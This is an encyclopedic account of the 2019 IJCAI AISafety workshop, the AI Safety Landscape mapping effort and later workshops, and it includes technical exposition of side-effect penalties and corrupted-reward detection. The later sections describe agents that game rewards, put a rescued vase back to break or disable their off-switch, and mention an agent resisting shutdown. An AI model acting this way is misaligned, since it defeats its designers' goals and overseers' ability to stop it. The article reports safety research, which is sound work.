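# AISafety 2019: the first IJCAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety, Macao

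## How the workshop was organised and who spoke

AISafety 2019 was a workshop on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), held on 11 and 12 August 2019 at the Venetian Macao Hotel Resort in Macao, during the 28th International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI-19). It was the first in a series that was still running in 2024. Its eight organisers wanted to bring together the safety engineers who judge whether a car or an industrial machine is safe enough to use and the researchers who study how a learning system can end up pursuing something its designers never intended. The workshop published 21 papers, and the second day was devoted to the AI Safety Landscape, a project to agree on a map of the field.

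IJCAI is one of the oldest general conferences in AI and takes papers from every part of the field. The 2019 meeting ran from 10 to 16 August, and IJCAI counted it as the second in China, after Beijing in 2013. *Proceedings of the Twenty-Eighth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Kraus, 2019) contains 964 papers, on topics from computer vision to scheduling.

A conference workshop is a small meeting held at the same venue, usually before the main programme begins. Its organisers write their own call for papers, recruit reviewers and invite speakers. Acceptance standards are usually lower than for the main conference, and authors often bring unfinished or speculative work because they want to debate it. Attendees in Macao had a wide choice of workshops. Robohub's *ijcai2019 in tweets tutorials and workshops* (2019) shows AISafety running on the same day as workshops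 on AI in education and on the UN's development goals.

### Two communities that seldom met

Safety engineering is much older than machine learning. An engineer who has to certify a braking system writes down what the system must do, lists the ways it could fail and the harm each could cause, and then uses tests and analysis to show that those failures are rare enough. This depends on being able to state the intended behaviour in advance. Nobody can do that in full for a neural network that recognises pedestrians. It learned from examples, and its behaviour on an image unlike those examples is hard to predict.

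Many alignment researchers studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. They worried about what happens when the reward leaves out something that people care about. Some of this work was about the more distant prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. The engineers had their own regulators, standards and conferences, while the alignment researchers mostly met at machine learning conferences, so the two groups had little occasion to read each other's papers.

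Two meetings earlier in 2019 had already tried to change this. The first was SafeAI, held on 27 January in Honolulu at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Its call for papers mentioned bridging short-term with long-term issues and industry with academia. CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, lists 22 papers from the day and keynotes by Sandeep Neema of DARPA, the US defence research agency, on "Assured Autonomy" and by Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padova on "Ethically Bounded AI". *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019) places a session on automated driving directly after one on "New Paradigms in AI and AGI Safety".

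The second was the Safe ML workshop in May, at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference. One of its main goals was to bring together the near-term and long-term research communities, according to *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019). About 100 people came. But of the 35 accepted papers, only five dealt with long-term safety or value alignment, while 14 dealt with adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters slightly to make a model fail. Krakovna also reported a warning from the panels that near-term and long-term problems often look alike, but a solution to one may not carry over to the other.

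### Organisers and call for papers

AISafety grew directly out of the Honolulu meeting. Four of SafeAI's five organisers also organised AISafety:

- Huáscar Espinoza, of the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), a French public research body
- Xiaowei Huang, of the University of Liverpool
- José Hernández-Orallo, of the Universitat Politècnica de València
- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge

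Four others joined them:

- Han Yu, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore
- Cynthia Chen, of the University of Hong Kong
- Freddy Lecue, of the Canadian arm of Thales, an aerospace and defence company
- Richard Mallah, of the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology

CSER sponsored the workshop. Money and organisers therefore came partly from people mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, and partly from institutions that build or certify machines. The following year's SafeAI call described AISafety as a "sister" workshop.

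According to the opening of the AISafety call for papers, the technical foundations and assumptions of traditional safety engineering become inadequate as people drop out of the control loop of learning machines, especially where machine learning acts on the physical world with growing autonomy. The call then invited work connecting the safety problems of present systems with research on more capable future ones, "up to and including Artificial General Intelligence", and listed ten questions and 18 topics.

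A safety engineer would recognise six of the ten questions. They cover how to build AI software architectures that people can trust, what makes interaction between people and automated decision systems safe, what industry has learned, where existing methods fall short, how to rate a system by its risks and weak points, and how to evaluate AI safety. The matching topics include continuous verification and validation (checking throughout a system's life that it meets its specification and that the specification fits the need) and runtime monitoring (watching a system while it operates). The organisers also called for reports from health care, car making, robotics and critical infrastructure.

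The concerns of alignment researchers hardly appear in the questions. They come in through the topic list, where six entries deal with the ways a learning agent can go wrong or slip out of control:

- side effects, which are changes to the world that the task did not require
- reward hacking, where an agent finds a way to score well without doing what the designers wanted, and the corruption of training
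- distributional shift, where conditions in use differ from those in training
- catastrophic forgetting, where new learning erases old, which the call paired with a "loss of values"
- corrigibility and interruptibility, meaning that people can correct an agent or switch it off without the agent resisting
- scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system that does more than people have time to check

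Two questions cover ethics. The first is whether engineers need to specify a "bounded morality" for AI systems, a phrase close to the title of Rossi's keynote in Honolulu. The second is how explainability, transparency and accountability contribute to safety. Legal matters appear in the topic list, under liability, safety standards and certification.

The call has one topic and one question on AGI. The question is how measures of capability and generality affect the level of risk, and how to trade them off against performance. It comes closest to explaining what the promised connection between present and future systems might be. Generality here is a matter of degree. A machine with a single job can go wrong in a limited range of situations, and a more general machine can go wrong in more, so an engineer and an AGI theorist could in principle be working at different points on one scale. The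 call doesn't develop this idea beyond the question. Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already surveyed the characteristics of AI systems that matter for safety in a related paper for SafeAI.

Little of this was new in May 2019. AISafety kept the eight questions in SafeAI's call, with some rewording, and added one on explainability and related features and another on evaluation. It also kept SafeAI's list of topics, except that explainable and interpretable AI replaced the effect of uncertainty. *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) repeats all ten questions nearly word for word and adds an eleventh, on safeguarding generative AI and large language models.

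### From submission to publication

Authors could submit four kinds of text. Full technical papers were six or seven pages long. There were two kinds of position paper, one for general topics and one for the AI Safety Landscape. Both were two to four pages long and argued for a view without having to report results. Anyone could also propose a technical talk by submitting an abstract of up to one page and a short biography of the speaker. This made room for engineers in industry, who might have useful experience to share but no research paper.

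The deadline for submitting papers was extended to 18 May 2019. Two or three members of the programme committee were to read each paper. Reviewing was single-blind, meaning that reviewers knew the authors' names but authors did not know theirs, though the organisers also accepted anonymous submissions. Authors were to hear the outcome on 7 June and send final versions by 20 June. The workshop was open to everyone, and at least one author of each accepted submission had to attend in Macao.

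Hernández-Orallo submitted the finished volume, *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, 2019), on 23 July to CEUR-WS, a free online publisher of computer science workshop proceedings. CEUR-WS published it as volume 2419 on 30 July, 12 days before the workshop began, so people could read the papers before the discussion.

The workshop's acceptance rate is unknown. The contents page of the proceedings lists only accepted papers, not the number of submissions. The 2024 workshop's rate, eight of 11 submissions according to Pedroza and colleagues, is weak evidence about 2019 because that workshop took place five years later and received far fewer submissions.

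### The two days and their speakers

The organisers promised a "highly interactive format" with more debate than usual. On the first day, authors were to pitch their papers briefly and then join a common panel to discuss both the individual papers and the issues they shared. The panel was meant to make authors respond to one another, which they seldom have to do in a conventional session of talks and short question periods. In their 2019 call, the organisers mentioned only pitches and panels. By 2024 the series had a more detailed format, with ten-minute talks and a "discussant" in each session who critically reviewed its papers.

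The second day was devoted to the AI Safety Landscape. The organisers had divided the field into "dimensions", and invited speakers were to give pitches on each, with structured panel discussions around them. SafeAI's *AI Safety Landscape* (2020) describes a continuing series of open meetings alongside both AISafety and SafeAI.

The best-documented speaker is John McDermid, a professor at the University of York and director of its Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which works on the safety of robots and autonomous systems. The university announced in *AI Safety 2019* that he would present on the second day. The only paper under the heading "Invited Talk" in the proceedings is *Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, by McDermid, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli. Safety assurance means the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting.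 The paper very probably corresponds to the talk York announced, though the announcement gives no title.

On 11 August Andreas Theodorou, who had a paper in the workshop, tweeted a quote from another talk, by Yang Liu, on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which had taken effect the year before. According to the tweet, preserved on Robohub, Liu said that the law had led China and the United States to bring in stricter privacy rules, and that "we want to follow it". A single tweet is thin evidence for the argument of a whole talk, and this one gives neither Liu's employer nor a title. It does suggest that the first day covered topics beyond those of the papers in the proceedings, none of which has "privacy" in its title.

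McDermid and Liu were probably not the only speakers, since the plan for the second day included an invited pitch on every dimension of the Landscape.

The workshop probably gave a best paper award, probably to *Metric Learning for Value Alignment*. Under a line of congratulations for the best workshop papers, Robohub reproduced a tweet of 11 August by William Hsu, who had co-written two of AISafety's posters. Hsu congratulated Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei, Francesca Rossi and K. Brent Venable, and tagged CSER and McDermid's programme at York. He did not name a paper or a workshop, but those four people had written exactly one paper for AISafety, CSER sponsored the workshop, and its invited speaker came from the York programme.

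### The shape of the proceedings

dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019*, an entry in an online bibliography of computer science, lists the volume's contents in full: McDermid's invited paper, 13 papers in four sessions, and seven posters.

| Part of the proceedings | Papers | What they deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Invited talk | 1 | Safety assurance of autonomous systems |
| Session 1: Safe Learning | 2 | Clinical trials; learning people's preferences |
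| Session 2: Reinforcement Learning Safety | 4 | Side effects, corrupted rewards, models of AGI safety proposals |
| Session 3: Safe Autonomous Vehicles | 3 | Errors and uncertainty in perception; safety violations in driving |
| Session 4: AI Value Alignment, Ethics and Bias | 4 | Checking and expressing values; moral dilemmas in driving; biased data |
| Posters | 7 | Mixed |

Adversarial examples had dominated Safe ML three months earlier, but only one of the 21 titles in Macao contains the word "adversarial". Work on agents with faulty or incomplete goals, a small minority at Safe ML, filled the second session. Victoria Krakovna, who had co-organised Safe ML, was an author of two of the session's four papers.

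The organisers grouped papers by subject, as workshops normally do, and this worked somewhat against their purpose. The reinforcement learning papers shared one session and the vehicle papers another, so a panel of one session's authors would mostly have brought together people working on similar topics. Any exchange between the two groups had to come from the audience or wait for the second day. The fourth session was more mixed, with a study of how people perceive moral decisions by self-driving cars and a paper on ethical utility functions. The posters were also mixed, and included a classification of the ways an agent can tamper with its own reward and an argument for system testing.

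## The AI Safety Landscape session and what followed

On its second day, the workshop turned to a problem that affected all of the papers. People who worked on AI safety had no agreed list of what the field contained, and they used the same words for different things. For example, safety engineers at York used "assurance" to mean the whole case for a system's safety, while researchers at DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory in London, used it for the tools with which people watch and control a running system. An engineer and an alignment researcher could therefore agree that a robot needed more assurance and then do quite different work.

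In slides for SafeAI in February 2020, the organisers argued that more agreement on terms would help people match up engineering concepts, theory and technical solutions, and see where the gaps were. They planned to list the subfields that anyone in AI safety ought to know, with the needs, challenges, practices and gaps of each. The list would include only generally accepted knowledge that applied to most AI safety problems. They hoped to turn it eventually into a "body of knowledge", a document that sets out what members of an engineering profession should know.

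### A first draft in Macao

At the first meeting, participants were to use the invited pitches and panels to agree provisionally on the scope of the field, draft a simple set of top-level categories, and plan how to coordinate with people already making similar maps. The organisers accepted that one meeting could not settle the details of any category.

Espinoza and colleagues published the proceedings before the workshop began, so the proceedings don't record how the day went. The organisers presented the Macao categories in New York six months later in a single graphic, but participants' comments on it give a fair idea of what it contained. One suggestion was to split "Foundations" into theory on one side and context and risk assessment on the other. Participants also asked whether runtime monitoring belonged under architecture, whether systems engineering practices belonged under process,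 whether ethics should have its own category, and whether the map needed a place for interaction between machines.

The Macao draft therefore probably had headings for foundations, runtime monitoring, processes and human-machine interaction, and combined ethics with another topic. If so, it divided the field according to the work of building and approving a system, as a safety engineer would. Side effects and reward hacking do not appear in the recorded comments, though both were topics in the call for papers.

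### Three maps that did not line up

The organisers named three existing maps with which they wanted to align the Landscape.

The Future of Life Institute had published a large map of research threads and the connections between them. *Richard Mallah*, the Institute's biography of the workshop organiser, describes this kind of mapping as part of his work there. The map drew on research priorities from 2015, which divided technical safety work into verification (does the system meet its specification?), validity (could it meet the specification and still do something unwanted?), security against attackers, and human control once the system is running. The Institute's idea of the field extended beyond technical work. In slides that pointed readers to the map, Krakovna (2017) listed governance and policy under a separate heading, with projects on responsibility for autonomous weapons and on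 the automation of jobs.

McDermid's Assuring Autonomy International Programme at York was writing a Body of Knowledge for people who have to show that a robot or self-driving vehicle is safe. Its four parts, roughly in the order an engineer would need them, are defining the required behaviour, implementing it, understanding and controlling deviations from it, and gaining approval to operate.

DeepMind's safety researchers had published the simplest of the maps in a 2018 blog post. They divided technical AI safety into specification (stating what the system should do), robustness (making sure it still does that in unfamiliar or hostile conditions) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it in use).

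Suppose that a delivery robot knocks over a vase in a hallway. Its place on each map depends on why it happened, and the maps group the possible causes differently:

| Why the vase broke | Future of Life Institute | York | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designers rewarded fast delivery and never mentioned vases | Validity | Defining required behaviour | Specification |
| The camera missed a glass vase unlike any in its training images | Validity | Implementing the behaviour, or controlling deviations from it | Robustness |
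| A caretaker saw the collision coming and had no way to stop the robot | Control | Controlling deviations | Assurance |

The Institute's "validity" covers both a bad specification and a false assumption about the robot's surroundings, which DeepMind's researchers put under two headings. York's part on deviations includes problems that DeepMind divides between robustness and assurance. York's fourth part, approval, has no counterpart in DeepMind's scheme. A regulator wants to see evidence about vases before the robot enters the hallway, whatever might cause a breakage.

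The maps differ because they serve different purposes. A researcher choosing a problem wants to know what kind of fault the broken vase represents, while an engineer seeking permission to operate wants to know what to do next and what to document. Both arrangements are reasonable, but renaming the headings would not turn one into the other. Anyone who wanted a single map had to choose one purpose or build something that could translate between them.

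### New York and the question of AGI

The second Landscape meeting took place on 6 February 2020 at Bloomberg's offices in New York, the day before SafeAI. Participants chose to translate between terms. They now had in mind an online, interactive knowledge base, a much bigger product than the series of workshop reports in the original plan. It would rearrange itself to suit researchers, engineers in industry, regulators and policymakers, and possibly journalists and the public. It would focus on how terms corresponded to one another, so in principle an engineer could have looked up "assurance" and found both meanings.

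Participants hadn't yet decided whether the knowledge base would be a wiki, or whether to build on existing taxonomies or start from scratch. They discussed a working group, moderation and incentives for contributors. People from more than a dozen organisations offered to help. The organisers expected the main contributions to come from York's programme, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and DEEL, a French and Canadian research project on dependable machine learning.

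Participants also found gaps in the Macao categories. Policy and governance were missing, although Krakovna had given them a heading three years earlier, and the social sciences, particularly psychology and economics, needed an important role. Participants asked how anyone can approve a system when so much of what could go wrong is unknown. Some thought that risk assessment for AI might need to start from something other than the engineer's usual list of hazards, perhaps the study of machine behaviour.

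The hardest question about scope was whether to include AGI. The case for including it was that many AGI safety problems have counterparts in present systems. The organisers gave value alignment and explainability as examples. The delivery robot ignores vases because its reward leaves them out, and a far more capable agent could ignore far more important things for the same reason. A map without AGI would separate research on the same fault in present systems and in AGI. There was also plenty of material to include. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) had already surveyed the problems, the proposed designs for safe AGI and public policy on AGI.

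The case against was that AGI was still hypothetical. Some of its problems differ from those of present systems and would not appear in practice until much more powerful systems existed, so studying them was less useful to engineers and regulators in the near term. For example, an agent might resist being switched off because it foresees that it could not then finish its task, but this was not a concern when certifying a lane-keeping system in 2020.

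Both arguments can be right, because how the problems are related is a separate question from who would use the map. The slides record no decision, but a knowledge base with different views for different users could have accommodated both arguments by including AGI while leaving it off the first screen shown to regulators.

The next day SafeAI held a session on considerations for the Landscape, and one of its two papers offered another way to treat AGI. *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) proposed treating generality, capability and control as quantities. AGI would then be a region towards the far end of some scales, so there would be no need to vote on whether it deserved a category. But this only works if people can measure generality and control well enough to place real systems on the scales, and this was a position paper arguing that such metrics would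 be useful.

The argument that AGI problems could wait has held up poorly. Within six years, engineers and regulators had to deal with systems much closer to the ones that some participants in New York had thought too remote to map. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a later attempt by other people to agree on research priorities for the field. Its organisers revised their 2025 list partly because autonomous AI agents were becoming more capable and more widely deployed.

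### What became of the map

The New York group promised a specification document within "a couple of months". It was to explain how the project would be governed and sustained and what form the Landscape would take, and to give a revised set of categories with notes on what each covered. The next meeting was planned for IJCAI in Japan that summer. EasyChair's *AISafety 2020* (2020), the call for that year's workshop, still invited position papers on the Landscape and mentioned plans for a special journal issue.

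The specification document seems never to have appeared. The only later publication under the project's name seems to be Hernández-Orallo's *AI Safety Landscape* (2020), a two-page paper for a workshop at a conference on dependable systems. Its subtitle describes a range from short-term engineering of specific systems to long-term AGI, so Hernández-Orallo, at least, still included AGI.

Some of the organisers continued mapping the field in a different way. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, which Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh had brought to the first SafeAI, was partly meant to make developers aware that design choices affect safety. In a later paper, *AI Paradigms and AI Safety*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2020) pointed out that researchers often study a safety issue under only one type of AI, such as interruptibility under reinforcement learning,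 and mapped a wider range of techniques to safety issues. Their map was useful for finding neglected combinations, but it was the work of one team, and the Landscape had been meant to produce a map that the field as a whole accepted.

By February 2021 the Landscape was no longer on the programme of the sister workshop. *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021) describes four sessions, two invited talks and 11 posters, but no session or update on the project.

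The idea was later revived. *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021), an October 2021 entry in a directory of standards organisations, describes a body that was developing an online, interactive, consensus-based knowledge base to cover terminology, technologies, research gaps, and the people and groups working in each subarea. This was nearly the same as the New York plan, and Mallah was the consortium's executive director in 2021. The consortium was very probably the Landscape under a new name, or at least its direct successor, though neither the directory nor Mallah's biography makes the connection.

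The organisers in Macao had set out to fix the fragmentation of work on AI safety, and the consortium did not resolve it. MIT now runs an online collection of datasets and taxonomies on AI risk, and its researchers still describe much the same problem, with work on these risks fragmented across papers, reports and overlapping frameworks.

### Later workshops

The workshop series outlasted the Landscape. The second AISafety was due to meet in Yokohama in July 2020, but IJCAI postponed its conference during the pandemic. The workshop took place online in January 2021, according to Espinoza, McDermid and colleagues (2020), in *The IJCAI-PRICAI-20 workshop on artificial intelligence safety (AISafety 2020)*. By then McDermid and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the defence company Lockheed Martin had joined the organisers, and Yu and Lecue had left. The first session listed in dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI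 2020* (2020) is on adversarial machine learning, which had hardly come up in Macao.

The August 2021 workshop was also online. dblp's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety)* lists the next two in Vienna in July 2022 and back in Macao in August 2023, the latter held jointly with a workshop on safe reinforcement learning.

The sixth workshop was held in Jeju, South Korea, on 4 August 2024 and lasted one day. It received 11 submissions, compared with 44 for the related workshop SafeAI in 2021. Pedroza and colleagues announced a particular focus on reinforcement learning, but the term does not appear in the title of any of the eight accepted papers. The papers were about assessing deep learning systems, adversarial attacks and privacy, detecting unfamiliar or machine-written text, and resilience to noise and hardware errors. One keynote was on aviation rules for machine learning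 and the other on Confiance.ai, a French research programme. Judging by the programme, engineers had largely taken over the workshop, with no session on value alignment or AGI.

AISafety does not appear on the workshop lists of IJCAI (2025) in Montreal or IJCAI (2026) in Bremen, but that alone doesn't show that the organisers have ended the series. The Bremen list does include separate workshops on safe AI agents, on making generative AI robust, on the safety of AI-generated content and on safe physical AI. The stated aim of SAFER, the workshop on agents, was to create a roadmap for trustworthy agentic AI, so people at IJCAI were still trying to map AI safety, though for one type of system at a time.

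## Papers on the safety of learning agents

Ten of the 21 papers in Macao dealt with agents that learn or plan their own behaviour. Most were about agents that have an incomplete reward, like the delivery robot's, or that observe the wrong reward. Two papers proposed general ways to stop an agent from causing side effects, and researchers were still adapting one of these in 2026.

### Penalties for side effects

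The delivery robot's designers could add a fine for broken vases, but then they would need one for spilt coffee, and another for everything else in the building. Both papers instead subtract a general penalty for disturbing the world:

total reward = task reward − weight × penalty

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) rejected a flat ban on irreversible changes, though it would be simpler than a penalty, because an agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. With a penalty, a large enough reward can justify breaking the eggs, but saving a few seconds won't justify breaking a vase.

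Any such penalty needs a baseline state to compare with the present one. Using the starting state, the obvious choice, can penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this with a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent has an incentive to take the dish away first.

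Comparing the present with a world in which the agent had never acted solves this, since the customer eats the sushi in both. But it creates a new problem. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the comparison world, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation, and the agent incurs a penalty for it at every later step. The agent does best by lifting the vase off, collecting the reward, and then putting it back on the belt to break.

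*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a "stepwise" baseline to prevent this, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant. At each step, the agent compares its latest action with doing nothing for that step. It incurs the penalty for the rescue once, when it earns the reward. Later comparisons start from a world where the vase is already safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

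Some damage appears only after a delay. For example, when an agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase falls, the baseline already includes the fall. Both papers address this by simulating the two branches forward, with the agent idle in each, and comparing the later outcomes.

The papers differ in how they measure the distance from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues count the situations that the agent can still bring about. Let R(x, s) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. It is 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks with each step needed, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. The relative reachability penalty is the average loss over all |S| states of the world:

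penalty = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

A cruder measure would check only whether the agent can get back to the baseline. Any irreversible act would then receive the maximum penalty, so an agent that had broken one vase could break another hundred without further penalty.

Turner and colleagues measure goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task, each with its own reward function. Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the most reward, discounted for delay, that the agent could still collect for goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing:

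penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)|

total reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)

Here λ is the weight. The division stops the penalty from growing merely because somebody wrote the auxiliary rewards in larger numbers.

Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues assume that designers will get the reward wrong, notice, and correct it. The agent must still be able to pursue the corrected goal, which nobody knows in advance. But damage that would make the correct goal unachievable usually affects many other goals too, so preserving the agent's ability to pursue an arbitrary set of goals tends to preserve its ability to pursue the correct one.

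AUP also penalises gains in ability, unlike relative reachability in its usual form. This is useful when an agent can disable its off-switch. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, disabling the switch makes the agent better able to pursue almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to this gain.

### A worked example

Suppose the delivery robot stands at the mailroom end of the hallway, with the vase between it and the office. The robot can do nothing, drive through the vase for a reward of 10, or go around it for a reward of 9, which is lower because the detour takes longer. Each choice counts as a single action.

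The world has four states, since the robot can be at either end and the vase can be intact or broken. Relative reachability counts a state as 1 if the robot can ever reach it and 0 if it can't. At the start, the robot can reach all four. Driving through the vase puts the two states with an intact vase out of reach, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5, while going round it incurs no penalty.

In an invented numerical example of AUP, an agent has three auxiliary goals whose values total 20 if it does nothing. AUP divides its penalty by this total.

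| | Do nothing | Drive through | Go round |
|---|---|---|---|
| States still reachable | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Relative reachability penalty** | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value of "keep flowers in the vase" | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Value of "be in the mailroom" | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Value of "sweep up broken china" | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| **AUP penalty, after dividing by 20** | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Task reward | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Total with relative reachability, weight 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
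| Total with AUP, weight 4 | 0 | 7.6 | 8.6 |

Driving through the vase changes the three values by 10, 1 and 1, a total of 12, which divided by 20 gives 0.6. One of those changes is a gain, because there is now broken china to sweep up. With a weight of 4, the robot goes around the vase under both penalties. With any weight below 2, it breaks the vase under both, so the result depends on the weight somebody chooses.

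### Tests in gridworlds

Both teams tested their penalties in gridworlds, small worlds made of squares, and scored the agents on a measure of safe performance that the agents couldn't see. Krakovna and colleagues tried every combination of three baselines and three distance measures, with 20 runs of each. On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0 in the sushi world, because the agent took the dish. With the inaction baseline, the usual discounted version of relative reachability scored 0 in the vase world, because the agent put the vase back. In another world, taking the shortest path to the goal meant pushing a box into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. An agent with no penalty took that path, as did agents with the cruder measure, whatever the baseline. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability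 and AUP both did well in all three worlds.

The team used scores on the hidden measure to choose each penalty's weight, so these results show what a penalty can do with a well-chosen weight. Real-world designers would not have that measure.

Turner and colleagues built five worlds, each testing for a different side effect: wedging a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to somebody. An agent with no penalty caused the first three. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) with 30 random goals avoided all five, and as few as five random goals could be enough.

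An agent using relative reachability in its original form, with the inaction baseline, disabled the off-switch and put the vase back. The team also changed one feature of AUP at a time, and found that the AUP agent disabled the switch if it counted only losses and put the vase back if it used the inaction baseline. AUP's advantage therefore came from its baseline and from counting gains, and the team expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same choices.

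The successful agents also had a perfect model of their world and planned nine steps ahead. A version of AUP that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because it compared acting with waiting for only one step, and an agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next. With the team's settings, a goal of staying switched on would have added an unscaled penalty of 1 for disabling the switch. If the comparison had been with actual shutdown, the unscaled penalty would have been 250.

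### Objections and later work

Doing nothing is not always a sensible baseline. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so compared with that baseline, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but they had no general way to define such baselines.

The stepwise baseline also puts no penalty on inaction, such as watching a vase roll off a shelf. AUP may even penalize a robot for catching the vase. Turner and colleagues wanted this passivity because they did not want agents to interfere with whatever was already happening. Designers who want a robot to prevent accidents can put that into its task reward, as both teams did with the vase on the belt. This is reasonable for accidents the robot didn't cause, but it works less well for the robot's own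 mistakes. A robot that has left a tap running may have been penalized when it opened the tap, but the flood is now part of the baseline, so the penalty gives it no reason to turn the tap off.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only changes for the worse. The agent is then not penalised for catching the vase, but by Turner and colleagues' argument, it could again gain by disabling its off-switch.

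*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposed rewarding an agent for remaining able to do tasks that people might set it later. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that both this method and AUP protect the agent's own options rather than other people's. For example, a robot parked across a doorway could inconvenience everybody in the building while keeping all of its own options.

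*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), a poster in Macao, dealt directly with harm to others. A robot estimated how well it would do in a cat's place and weighed that estimate against its own prospects. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often but learned to survive more slowly. The robot had to know where the cat was even when the cat was out of sight. *EMOTE* (2023), a later project on empathic agents, notes that the other agent in this work moved at random.

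Some harms don't reduce anybody's options. A post from the Future of Life Institute (2018) acknowledged that people might care about effects that relative reachability would miss for this reason. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes penalising large changes as a coarse approximation of what designers want left alone. Krakovna told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, that she was not very certain why one would use a separate penalty instead of having the agent learn people's preferences directly, but that the penalty might make the agent's reward easier for people to interpret.

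Scaling was the most obvious weakness in 2019. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, and a world with a million states has a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using a representative sample of states. AUP needs only one learned value function per auxiliary goal. In 2020, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, applied AUP to large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. A single random auxiliary goal was enough to avoid side effects there, with little loss in task performance. *All's Well That Ends Well*, by Griffin and colleagues (2022), proposed penalties based on distance between states as another scalable option, but tested them only in gridworlds.

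Choosing the weight of AUP's penalty remained a problem. Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Overman and Bayati (2026) point out in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that this gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Their method for language-model agents keeps the form of the penalty, but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and automatically raises the weight after bad outcomes.

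Other recent work on language-model agents has returned to specifying harms in advance. *RLVP* (2026) trains agents with penalties for specific violations that a program can check. In one test this cut harmful actions about sixfold, though the small model rarely completed the task with or without the penalty. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), developers can now label an agent's tools as read-only or destructive, and one runtime guard blocks actions that are hard to reverse. Specifying harms is practical here because the list of software tools is finite and the effects of deleting a file are well known. A robot in a hallway has no such list, and the 2019 penalties were meant for harms that nobody had thought to specify.

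### Corrupted rewards

A side-effect penalty assumes that the agent observes its task reward correctly. A bad state can look excellent if the agent's sensor is broken or the agent has found a way to fool it. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) started from an earlier theorem that no agent can solve this problem in general, because a false reward looks exactly like a true one. They therefore assumed that true rewards change gradually between nearby states, while false ones stand out as spikes.

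The designer supplies a distance between states, and the true rewards of two states may differ by no more than that distance. The algorithm ranks states by how badly their displayed rewards break this rule and removes the worst ones until no violations remain. It then gives each removed state the lowest reward consistent with those of its remaining neighbours. In one five-by-five grid, a corner square displayed a reward of 11 beside squares showing 6 and 7, and the algorithm restored its true value of 6. An ordinary agent pursued the false rewards and collected a total true reward of 48. An agent using the corrected rewards collected 64, as much as an agent trained on the true rewards, but needed nearly twice as many training episodes.

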